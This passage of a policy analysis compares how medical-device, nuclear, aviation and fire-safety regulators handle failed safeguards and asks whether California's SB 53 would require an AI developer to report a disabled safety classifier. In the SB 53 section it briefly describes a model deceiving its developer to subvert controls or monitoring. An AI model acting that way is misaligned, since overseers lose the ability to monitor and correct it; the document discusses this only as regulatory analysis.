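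Companies must keep records of the corrections they do not report. Each record must include a justification for not reporting, a designated person must review that justification, and the company must keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life. Companies need not report changes that improve a device's performance or quality without reducing a risk to health, so a company could be tempted to describe a safety repair as an improvement. The record helps guard against this because an inspector can later read the company's reasoning.

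### Warning people before the grade is ready

The company can act before the FDA reviews its strategy or classifies the recall. GAO found that the FDA classified Class I recalls begun in 2024, which involve the most dangerous faults, an average of 32 business days after they started, down from 45 in 2020. Class III recalls, which involve the least dangerous faults, took about as long in 2024, at 33 days.

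So customers usually receive the company's first letter several weeks before the FDA officially grades the recall. The FDA says the company should mark its letters "urgent" for Class I and Class II recalls, but the company has to predict the class when it sends that first letter.

Until recently, the FDA often classified a high-risk recall before telling the public about it. FDA's *What is an Early Alert?* describes a pilot, announced on 21 November 2024, in which the agency began publishing potentially high-risk corrections and removals sooner, even if it had not yet decided whether they met the legal definition of a recall. The pilot covered only some specialties, including heart devices and urology. On 29 September 2025, the FDA extended the alerts to all types of medical device, but still only for potentially high-risk cases.

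The alerts can be much faster. GAO describes one that the FDA published three business days after the manufacturer began its recall. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the FDA posted an alert in December 2024, 14 days after Medline wrote to customers about its fluid delivery sets. Earlier that year, nearly four months had passed between Medline's message about another fault and the FDA's public notice. These examples don't establish how quickly a typical alert appears. Because the FDA publishes alerts before it has finished its evaluation, some will presumably be about faults that later prove less dangerous than it feared.

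### The European process

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines a field safety corrective action as a step the manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device on the market. The manufacturer tells users about it in a field safety notice.

A "serious incident" can include a fault that harmed no one. Under Article 2 of the regulation, an incident includes any malfunction of a device or decline in its performance. It is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. If a heart monitor's alarm fails but a nurse happens to walk in in time, the manufacturer may have a serious incident to report, even though the event would count as a near miss under other safety rules.

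Article 87 sets the deadlines, which run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident or threat:

- 2 days for a serious public health threat
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health
- 15 days for other serious incidents

These are outer limits. The manufacturer must report an ordinary serious incident immediately once it has established that the device caused it or could reasonably have caused it. If it is unsure whether the incident is reportable, it must report anyway, and it may send an incomplete report first. A company therefore gains little by investigating slowly. In the example above, if the fault counted as a serious incident, an EU report would have been due by 16 March, two months before the Part 806 report. Manufacturers must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents, which could reveal a device that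 is slowly getting worse.

A manufacturer in the EU must report a corrective action before carrying it out, unless the case is urgent. It must also send the national regulator a draft of the field safety notice for comment.

Article 89 requires the notice to identify the manufacturer and the affected devices, and to explain the malfunction and its risks clearly and "without understating the level of risk". The explanation must cover risks to "patients, users or other persons", which includes bystanders. The notice must also tell users everything they need to do. It has to be in a language that the member state chooses, and its content should be the same across the EU unless a national situation justifies a difference. The manufacturer also enters the notice in an electronic system where the public can read it.

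The regulator evaluates the risk and whether the manufacturer's response is adequate. Its criteria resemble the FDA's but also include how detectable the problem is and how likely it is to recur. The regulator does not turn its evaluation into a numbered class. If the same device causes concern in several countries, their regulators coordinate and one takes the lead.

### A proposal to allow more time

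On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that do not involve a public health threat, a death or a serious deterioration in health, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz and Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The plan was still a proposal in March 2026, when Amand-Eeckhout (2026) summarised it for the European Parliament's research service.

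The change could matter most when nobody has been hurt yet. Deaths and unexpected serious injuries already fall under the 10-day deadline, so the 15-day deadline applies largely to incidents that could have had those results but didn't. If the new exceptions cover only harm that has already happened, manufacturers would have twice as long to report near misses. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies the reform mainly by the costs of the current rules, which an evaluation found were often disproportionate. The proposal would also have the European Medicines Agency help national regulators coordinate their work on incident reports.

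### When the broken part is the alarm

Some medical devices have built-in protections that can fail while the rest of the device works. A continuous glucose monitor, for example, tracks the blood sugar of a person with diabetes and sounds an alarm when the level is dangerously low or high. Many people get the alarm on a phone, but some carry a separate receiver. In 2025 Dexcom, which makes these monitors, warned that the speaker in some of its receivers could stop working. Defective foam or an assembly error could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board.

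The receivers kept taking accurate readings, so in the terms used for AI safeguards, they failed open. AdaptHealth's *Urgent Medical Device Correction Dexcom Speaker Malfunction* (2025), a supplier's version of the warning, explains that an affected receiver would still vibrate and show the alert on its screen. A sleeping person could easily miss this second layer of protection.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Glucose Receiver* (2025) records that Dexcom emailed its first notice on 12 May and sent an update on 9 June. The FDA posted the recall in its database as Class I on 16 June. The entry covers 602,445 G7 receivers, and MedTech Dive (2025) put the total across all affected models at more than 700,000. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Dexcom recalls 19 glucose monitor models*, the FDA issued a news release on 17 July, more than nine weeks after Dexcom's first email. The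 FDA's early alert pilot did not yet cover every type of device and probably excluded glucose monitors.

FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* reports at least 56 injuries and no deaths. It also repeats Dexcom's instructions to check online whether a receiver was affected and, if so, ask for a free replacement. Dexcom told all users, including those whose receivers were not listed as affected, to test the speaker each time they charged the device. It also told them to remember that a speaker that beeped during the test could still fail later without warning, and to tell anyone else who relied on the alarm, such as a parent or partner.

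These are good instructions because they let people act before the replacement arrives and correct the false reassurance that a successful test might give. A notice that mentioned only a "speaker issue" would have left users to work out that they might sleep through a dangerous low.

The FDA chose Class I even though complaints were rare. Dexcom told customers in June that it had received 112 complaints about the fault, a reported rate of 0.015% of receivers. The true rate was probably higher, because someone whose speaker has failed may not notice until an alarm should have sounded. If the 56 injuries were among the 112 complaints, half of the people who complained had already had a serious event, such as a seizure or loss of consciousness, which also suggests underreporting. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that a hidden fault in a safeguard is safe.

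Earlier in 2025, Dexcom had issued a Class II recall of another receiver, the G6 touchscreen model, because in rare situations it might not give high or low glucose alerts. Dexcom advised users to check their readings regularly and restart the receiver. Both faults could silence a warning about the same danger, so the FDA evidently does not grade a fault only by which protection has failed. The grades may differ because of how often the protection fails and whether users have another way to notice, but the FDA does not publish its reasoning.

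### How many people get the message?

GAO gives no overall figure for the share of users that recall notices reach. The FDA has some of the data needed to calculate one, because it asks companies for regular status reports on how many customers they have notified, how many have replied and how many products they have fixed or got back. But officials told GAO that they often do not review these reports or carry out in-person checks, because they have too few staff and give priority to Class I recalls and the early stages of the process. Companies also do not have to run effectiveness checks on every recall. As a result, the FDA may not know in many cases whether a warning reached users.

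In early 2025, a federal hiring freeze made the shortage worse by stopping the responsible office from filling three new recall positions. The office also lost a contract for a fourth person.

Warnings can also stop at an intermediary. FDA officials described cases in which they wanted a manufacturer to contact patients, but the company thought telling their doctors was enough. When a company starts a recall itself, the FDA can encourage it to do more but cannot require it to change its recall strategy. If the company refuses to make a public announcement, the FDA can publish its own, but some of the groups that GAO interviewed said people become confused when the FDA's message differs from the company's. When AI developers sell through other businesses, their warnings could similarly stop at those businesses.

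The FDA can order a recall and take control of the recall strategy, but it must first order the company to stop distributing the device and then offer it a hearing. Officials consider this process slow and expensive. The FDA has used the power four times since receiving it in 1990, most recently in 1992. Negotiation sometimes works. In one case, a company that wanted only to change a device's instructions agreed to remove the device after a series of emails and calls with the FDA.

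Some warnings are misdirected or become outdated. GAO reviewed one article that described recall letters going to the wrong people. Another described a pacemaker recall in which failures increased after the first warning, but nobody told patients directly about the higher risk.

A warning can also stay in place too long, after the fault has been fixed. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the company finishing its work, but it missed that target in 74% of cases. The Class I recalls it closed took an average of 632 business days from start to finish, or about two and a half years. That average covers only the 98 recalls, out of 350, that the FDA had closed. A trade association told GAO that patients may avoid a device that its maker has already repaired, and perhaps choose a less helpful treatment.

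GAO's timing figures deserve more weight than the complaints because they come from FDA records of thousands of recalls, while the complaints come mainly from ten groups that GAO chose to interview. GAO recommended that the health department plan its staffing for recalls and consider whether the FDA needs more power over companies' strategies. The department agreed to the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

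### The wait before the first warning

None of these figures includes the time between a manufacturer learning of a fault and deciding to act. GAO measures from the start of the recall. The earlier period may be the most dangerous for users, because they have no warning.

In one case, a recall began about a year or more after the FDA learned that a device had injured people. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspecting a factory discovered that a blanket for warming patients with hypothermia had become too hot and burned people's skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns as required, and had no proper procedure for reporting them. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began the recall that December.

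A much larger case began in June 2021, when Philips Respironics started recalling breathing machines because their noise-dampening foam could break down, and users might then inhale particles or chemicals from it. FDA inspectors later found that the company had known of problems with degrading foam by 2015. According to MedTech Dive, the recall covered more than 15 million respiratory devices, including CPAP machines, which people with sleep apnoea use every night to keep their airways open. Users would have had little chance of discovering the fault themselves because the foam was inside the machine.

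According to GAO, the FDA received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the CPAP machine between 2021 and its removal from the market in 2024. These reports do not prove that the machine caused any of the deaths, and publicity about the recall probably prompted many of the reports. The notices started late and were slow to reach people. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA judged the company's efforts to notify users inadequate and ordered it to do more.

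Part 806 gives users little protection against a wait like this, because its deadline of 10 working days begins only when a company starts to correct the fault, even if it has known about the fault for years.

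## How do other regulators learn of failures before anyone is harmed?

American device makers have a second reporting duty, which applies even if they have not started a repair. Under Part 803 of the federal regulations, a manufacturer must tell the FDA about certain malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. In the earlier example, a company discovers a dangerous fault on 1 March 2026 and begins to correct it on 1 May. Its Part 803 report is due on 31 March, 45 days before its report on the correction.

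These reports feed a public registry, which works fairly well for events that somebody noticed but badly for protections that fail without a visible incident. Nuclear, aviation and fire-safety rules address such failures more directly by requiring people to act on a disabled protection even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The malfunction rule

According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report when it has information that reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device has malfunctioned and would be likely to cause or contribute to one if the malfunction happened again. The malfunction rule is close to a condition trigger, because the device need not have hurt anyone. As under the EU rule, a manufacturer probably has to report an alarm that failed to sound,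 even if somebody noticed the danger in time.

Part 803 defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and those specifications include every claim on the device's label. Malfunctions are therefore judged against the company's own description of its product, as are the deviations Anthropic has promised to report.

The word "likely" leaves room for judgement, because a company need not report a malfunction if a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. The company must keep the information behind that conclusion on file, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally Applicable Requirements for Individual Adverse Event Reports*. The FDA presumes that a malfunction that has already caused a death or serious injury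 is likely to do so again. That presumption does not cover malfunctions that have yet to hurt anyone, so the company decides whether to report the ones that outsiders are least likely to hear about some other way.

A manufacturer's 30 days to report generally start when any employee learns of a reportable event from any source, so a complaint to a support desk can be enough. The manufacturer must then investigate and report whatever it could find out by contacting the person who complained, checking its own files or testing the device. If any information is missing, it explains why and sends the information later.

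Importers and hospitals have narrower duties.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
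| Importer | Malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they recur | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals may report malfunctions but do not have to, even though a nurse is often the first to see an alarm fail. Businesses that deploy an AI model likewise tend to hear about faults before the developer does.

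### What the public can look up

The FDA publishes the reports in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database that anyone can search. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) counted about 4.4 million manufacturer reports between September 2019 and December 2022. About 65% described malfunctions, 35% serious injuries and 0.3% deaths. The malfunction rule therefore brings in many reports of faults that have not injured anyone. But manufacturers filed roughly 110,000 reports of all kinds a month, far more than FDA staff could read closely.

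Europe's equivalent is EUDAMED, a European Commission database in which manufacturers are eventually supposed to file incident reports and field safety notices. The vigilance module, which would hold these filings, is years late and was not among the first four modules that the Commission made compulsory on 28 May 2026. Until it becomes compulsory, manufacturers report to national regulators, and a hospital that wants to know how a device has performed across the EU may have to search country by country.

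### What the registries miss

Many reports arrive late. Everhart and colleagues compared the date each manufacturer learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The FDA received 71% of reports within the 30-day deadline, 4.5% between one and six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9% after more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or impossible dates, so the true share of late reports could be considerably higher. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests the FDA could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

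Other events never reach the registry. In 1986, GAO estimated that fewer than 1% of hospitals' device problems reached the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so that estimate is not a reliable guide to today's system. But Congress has not added a comparable requirement for malfunctions that hospital staff see and the manufacturer never hears about.

The FDA itself once kept many reports out of public view. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the agency had let some manufacturers file summaries of well-known problems in a separate system, which had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database, MAUDE, contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that staplers rarely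 failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data.

MAUDE also has no count of the devices in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Suppose one pump has 200 reports and a million patients, and another has 20 reports and 10,000 patients. The second pump's reported rate is ten times the first's, but that might only mean that the second company's customers complain more.

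Finally, a report does not prove that the device caused the harm. Manufacturers must report when a device "may have" contributed. That standard is sensible if the aim is to hear early, but it can also produce reports about patients who died of the illness the device was treating. The reports are best used as leads for investigation.

### AI devices in the registry

The FDA has authorised many medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for signs of stroke in brain scans. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the MAUDE reports for about 950 of these devices, authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The others may almost never fail, or their failures may go unreported. If a radiologist overrules a wrong reading, for example, no patient is hurt and the radiologist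 may not think of the mistake as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues conclude that the current system is not adequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

Recall records capture some faults that are not obvious in MAUDE. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025). Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation before they went on sale. The early recalls may reflect faults that better testing would have caught, or companies may watch new products more closely. Recall data include only the faults that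 a company decided to act on.

Gradual loss of accuracy is hard to detect from either kind of record. Suppose an AI tool finds 90% of lung tumours when a hospital installs it. The hospital then buys new scanners, whose images differ slightly from those used in training, and the tool's detection rate falls to 80%. For every 1,000 patients with a tumour, it now misses 200 instead of 100. Staff can't recognise the change from a single miss, because the tool was labelled as likely to miss some tumours. The decline would count as a malfunction under Part 803 if someone established that the tool no longer met its specifications, but people who see only single cases have little reason to file a report.

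Someone has to compare miss rates to detect the decline, and small samples are not much help. Among 20 confirmed tumours, the weakened tool would miss four on average, but a tool that still detected 90% of tumours would miss four or more about 13% of the time by chance. The hospital therefore needs many confirmed cases, and it may wait months to learn which patients had tumours. The EU's requirement to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents suits this problem better than a rule about single events, although it still depends on somebody counting the incidents.

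Chatbot safeguards can also weaken gradually. If a chatbot ends its crisis response a little sooner after each update, each conversation may look acceptable on its own, and a complaint registry would probably not reveal the decline until it was large.

### Eight hours to report a degraded nuclear barrier

eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, current to July 2026, requires the operator of an American nuclear plant to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as practical, and always within eight hours, if an event or condition leaves the plant or its principal safety barriers "seriously degraded". The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment structure. The duty applies even if the plant has released no radiation.

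The operator has the same eight hours to report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, such as shutting down the reactor or removing heat from it. This duty does not apply if one component fails while backup equipment in the same system is available and able to do the job. The distinction suits any system with layers of protection. By analogy, an AI company might not have to report one broken classifier if an equivalent one was still running, but would have to report a setting like Anthropic's, which turned off both the live filter and the logs that reviewers relied on.

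The first notification can be brief because the operator must keep the NRC informed as the event continues. It must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition, whether protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. A fuller written report follows. The operator must also report degraded conditions that have already ended, if they occurred within three years before it discovered them. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap would fall well within such a period.

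The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, published in September 2024, gives examples of what counts as "seriously degraded". In one, radioactivity measurements suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed, but this indirect method had greatly understated the damage. After the plant shut down, inspectors found holes in about 300 rods, spread over 136 of its 157 fuel assemblies, because metal debris left over from repairs had worn through the cladding. The operator had to report the failures because they far exceeded what it had expected. Operators do not have to report normal wear that the plant's maintenance programme already treats as acceptable. The NRC can make this distinction because engineers write down beforehand how much leakage or wear each barrier should have.

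The NRC is more lenient than the FDA about when the reporting period begins. If the operator cannot readily tell whether a barrier is seriously degraded, the eight hours begin when the operator's evaluation confirms that it is. The guidance describes a plant where tests confirmed four leaking pieces of fuel and suggested twelve more. The operator did not have to notify the NRC while investigating, and further tests showed that the other twelve were sound.

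The NRC chose this approach because earlier reporting would lead operators to send notifications and then retract them. Its guidance discourages slow investigations only by saying that the effort put into an evaluation should match the potential safety significance of the problem. This leniency is probably less risky for the NRC than it would be for an AI regulator, since the NRC has inspectors stationed at the plants.

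The NRC posts most of these notifications online for the public, and on days without any it reports that there were none, as in its *Event Notification Report for July 16, 2026* (2026). Because reporting is compulsory, the absence of notifications is more informative than a company's silence under a voluntary rule.

### Pressure to report less

Operators have objected to the number of reports. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to drop every immediate notification that did not involve an emergency. The NRC drafted a narrower revision, described in its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. The draft would have removed the immediate reports for several events, including conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, but kept the report for degraded barriers unchanged. The NRC estimated the net saving at about $3.7 million over the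 remaining lives of the country's reactors, a small sum for an industry of that size.

The rule may still change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a broader proposal would update the reporting of events that are not emergencies. The NRC published the proposal on 24 September 2026 and took comments until 9 November (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The final version is expected on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). A separate set of reactor licensing rules, which the NRC finalised in March 2026, repeats the eight-hour duty for degraded barriers (eCFR). So far, the NRC has kept prompt reporting for its most important protections while trying to cut paperwork.

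### Flying with something broken

Airlines could not operate if every faulty part grounded an aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a minimum equipment list for each airline's aircraft, which sets out what may be out of order and under what conditions. The airline bases its list on a master list for that type of aircraft and cannot allow more than the master list does. The list cannot include equipment that is essential for safe operation in all conditions.

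When a listed item fails, mechanics record the fault and attach a placard telling the crew that the item does not work. The list may also require a substitute precaution, such as an extra check before each flight or a ban on flying into icy conditions. The captain can see the records and may refuse to take the aircraft.

Recording the fault also starts a repair deadline. The limit is usually 3, 10 or 120 calendar days, depending on the item, though some items have their own limits. The count starts the next day, so if a mechanic records a fault with a 10-day limit on 2 March, the airline must repair it by the end of 12 March. Some airlines are allowed to extend certain limits, but they must tell the FAA when they do.

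The main advantage of this system is that engineers decide before a protection fails how long it can be missing, when no passengers are waiting at the gate. AI companies without such a list must decide during an outage, when they would lose customers by taking the product offline. If a backup instrument breaks, the people who can compensate for it are told and the regulator can inspect the records, but passengers and the wider public are not notified.

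### A tag on the sprinkler valve

Building owners follow similar steps when a sprinkler system is out of service. The usual American standard, the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 25, is binding where a state or city has adopted it. It calls a system "impaired" if it is out of order enough that it might not work in a fire.

The owner names an impairment coordinator to manage any loss of fire protection. Before a planned shutdown, the coordinator works out which areas will lose protection and for how long, and looks for ways to reduce the danger. The coordinator then notifies the fire department, the insurer, the alarm company and the supervisors of the affected areas, among others. A tag goes on the control valves and on the connections that firefighters use to pump water into the system, so that they don't waste time on a system that cannot work. If a pipe bursts, the coordinator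 takes the same steps once someone discovers the fault.

If the system is out of service for more than 10 hours in a 24-hour period, the coordinator must also evacuate the affected part of the building, set up a temporary water supply, control flammable materials and anything that could ignite them, or post a fire watch, a person who patrols the area looking for fire and can raise the alarm. An AI company could similarly have staff review conversations while a classifier is down, although a small team reading millions of messages would be much less thorough than one person patrolling a corridor.

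When the repair is done, the coordinator tests the system, tells the same people that it works again, and removes the tag. The notice that the system works again is easy to forget, and in many device recalls no similar notice goes out promptly.

The tag and the notifications reveal a weakness that an arsonist could use, but fire authorities evidently consider the warning worth the risk. They also limit its audience, since the coordinator informs firefighters and supervisors but does not have to announce the outage to the public.

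### Boeing's missing alert

Labels and repair deadlines work only if the people who maintain a machine know that something is broken. Boeing knew of a fault in the 737 MAX that the airlines did not know about.

A sensor on each side of the 737 MAX's nose measures the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display an "AOA Disagree" alert if the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In 2017, several months after the first deliveries, Boeing engineers discovered that the alert worked only on the roughly one in five aircraft whose buyers had also chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

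Boeing said in a public statement on 5 May 2019 that its engineers had reviewed the fault in 2017 and concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, so the company left the repair for the next planned update of the display software. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had scheduled that update for 2020. Meanwhile, Boeing kept delivering aircraft without a working alert, and pilots' manuals continued to describe the alert as though it worked.

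On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. About a week later, Boeing told airlines and the FAA that the alert depended on the optional gauge. The FAA reviewed the fault and agreed that it was low risk, but said that earlier communication with airlines would have helped reduce or eliminate possible confusion.

Only Boeing knew about the fault, and it judged for itself whether the fault mattered. The company may have believed its engineers' conclusion, which has some support from the FAA's later review. But if airlines had known, they could have made their own judgment, or at least corrected their manuals. A rule requiring Boeing to report any standard alert that didn't work as described would have applied regardless of how dangerous the company thought the fault was.

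A working alert might have prevented the Lion Air crash, probably by helping mechanics find a faulty sensor the night before rather than by helping the pilots on the last flight. The sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, more than enough to trigger the alert. The crew flying the same aircraft the previous evening nearly lost control but recovered, and they reported the symptoms they had seen. Mechanics worked on the airspeed and altitude systems overnight but did not find the fault. Because the alert never appeared, the crew could not report it, and the mechanics lacked a clue that pointed to the sensor. They might have missed the fault even with that clue, but they would have had a better chance of finding it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed the missing alert among the contributing factors in its 2019 report.

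The alert would not have corrected the design flaw, which was that a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a bad reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the alert would have told the crew only that two sensors disagreed, not what was moving the aircraft or how to stop it. Airlines had known about the missing alert for four months when a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after another sensor failure, killing 157 people.

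## Must an AI developer tell an American regulator?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain safety incidents to the state. A broken safeguard seldom counts as one, because most of the reporting duties begin only after someone has been hurt. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have covered some failed safeguards, but the state replaced that wording before it took effect. Members of Congress proposed federal rules in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

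### Who has to report in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the statute's penalties apply only to large ones. A business that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

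The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A bioweapons classifier guards against such a risk. The law does very little for people who depend on safeguards that protect individual users, such as a crisis response for suicidal users, because failures of these safeguards harm people one at a time and so don't meet the definition.

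### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report an event if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
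4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first three apply only once harm has occurred. If a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the company would have nothing to report under this definition.

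Only the deception rule can require a report when no one has been injured, and it depends on how the safeguard failed. A developer may have to report that a model tricked its monitor into ignoring it, but does not have to report that an engineer turned off the same monitor by mistake, even though the model is unmonitored in both cases.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not create a separate duty to warn about a dangerous fault.

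The first report need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From January 2027 the Office will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, from which Californians may learn roughly what happened, but probably not at which company.

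### Regular reports on internal use

Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office. They are also exempt from the public records law.

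The summaries could alert the state to a degraded safeguard before any harm occurs. But they cover only the assessments the developer has made, so they will omit any part of the system it has overlooked. The law also does not require the developer to list failures since the last assessment.

### Applying the law to the classifier gap

Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for its outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The law was in force for the last few months of that period, including when the company discovered the gap. Anthropic would almost certainly count as a large frontier developer.

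The weights rule does not cover the gap, because the contractors typed messages to the models and had no access to the weights. The rule about harm from a catastrophic risk does not cover it either, because Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the models to cause harm. Anthropic did not lose control of a model in the law's sense, since the models were doing what people asked, and in any case nobody was injured. The deception rule does not apply because a badly designed software setting, rather than a deceptive model, disabled the classifiers.

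SB 53 therefore almost certainly did not require an incident report. If investigators later traced a biological attack to one of those conversations, the developer could have to report it within 15 days of that discovery, too late to prevent the attack.

The duty to send regular summaries is less clear. Under the law, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not "deploying" it, and rating answers for training seems to fit that exclusion. It is unclear whether such rating is instead "internal use", because the law does not define the term. If it is, and Anthropic assessed the resulting risk after it found the gap, the company should have sent the Office a summary of that assessment. It could have done so months before its public report in August, and the confidentiality rules would have kept the public from finding out.

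### Can silence break the law?

SB 53 may also apply indirectly to a failed safeguard. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. If the developer commits in that framework to checking every conversation with a classifier, an outage could breach the law. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

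However, the law does not require the company to report such a breach, and a company that reports one voluntarily gives the attorney general evidence against itself. American medical device rules partly avoid this problem by letting a manufacturer report a correction without admitting that its device caused an injury.

Companies also write their own frameworks, and can include terms that allow exceptions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, lets the company depart from the protections it describes if it later reports noteworthy departures. If a company included such a term in the framework it publishes under SB 53, an accidental outage might not breach the framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework has a stricter duty, because it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

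The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on classifiers that were off for the contractors. The error was probably material, because the classifiers supported the published risk rating. Anthropic has a good argument that it made the statement honestly, since it says it had overlooked the contractors' platforms. It is harder to decide whether the statement was reasonable, because Anthropic had designed the setting itself and could have checked which traffic it affected.

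Anthropic knew about the gap by April but did not publish a correction until August. SB 53 bans *making* a false statement. It does not expressly require a company to correct an old one and does not mention omissions, so leaving the February report online was probably lawful. A court could take a broader view of what counts as misleading, but the law is less than a year old, and a cautious company would have little reason to expect that from the law's wording.

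A new statement would be riskier. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. Suppose it learns on 1 April that a classifier is off, then releases a new model on 20 April. If a summary relies on the classifier working, the developer knows the summary is false and cannot plead good faith. So a company that releases models often will find it hard to stay silent about a safeguard that is still broken, unless its summaries are vague. But if it repairs the classifier by 19 April, the summary is true and it can stay silent about the failure. The indirect rules may therefore encourage quick repairs more than disclosure.

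### Who would catch a false statement?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the AI policy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. The state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

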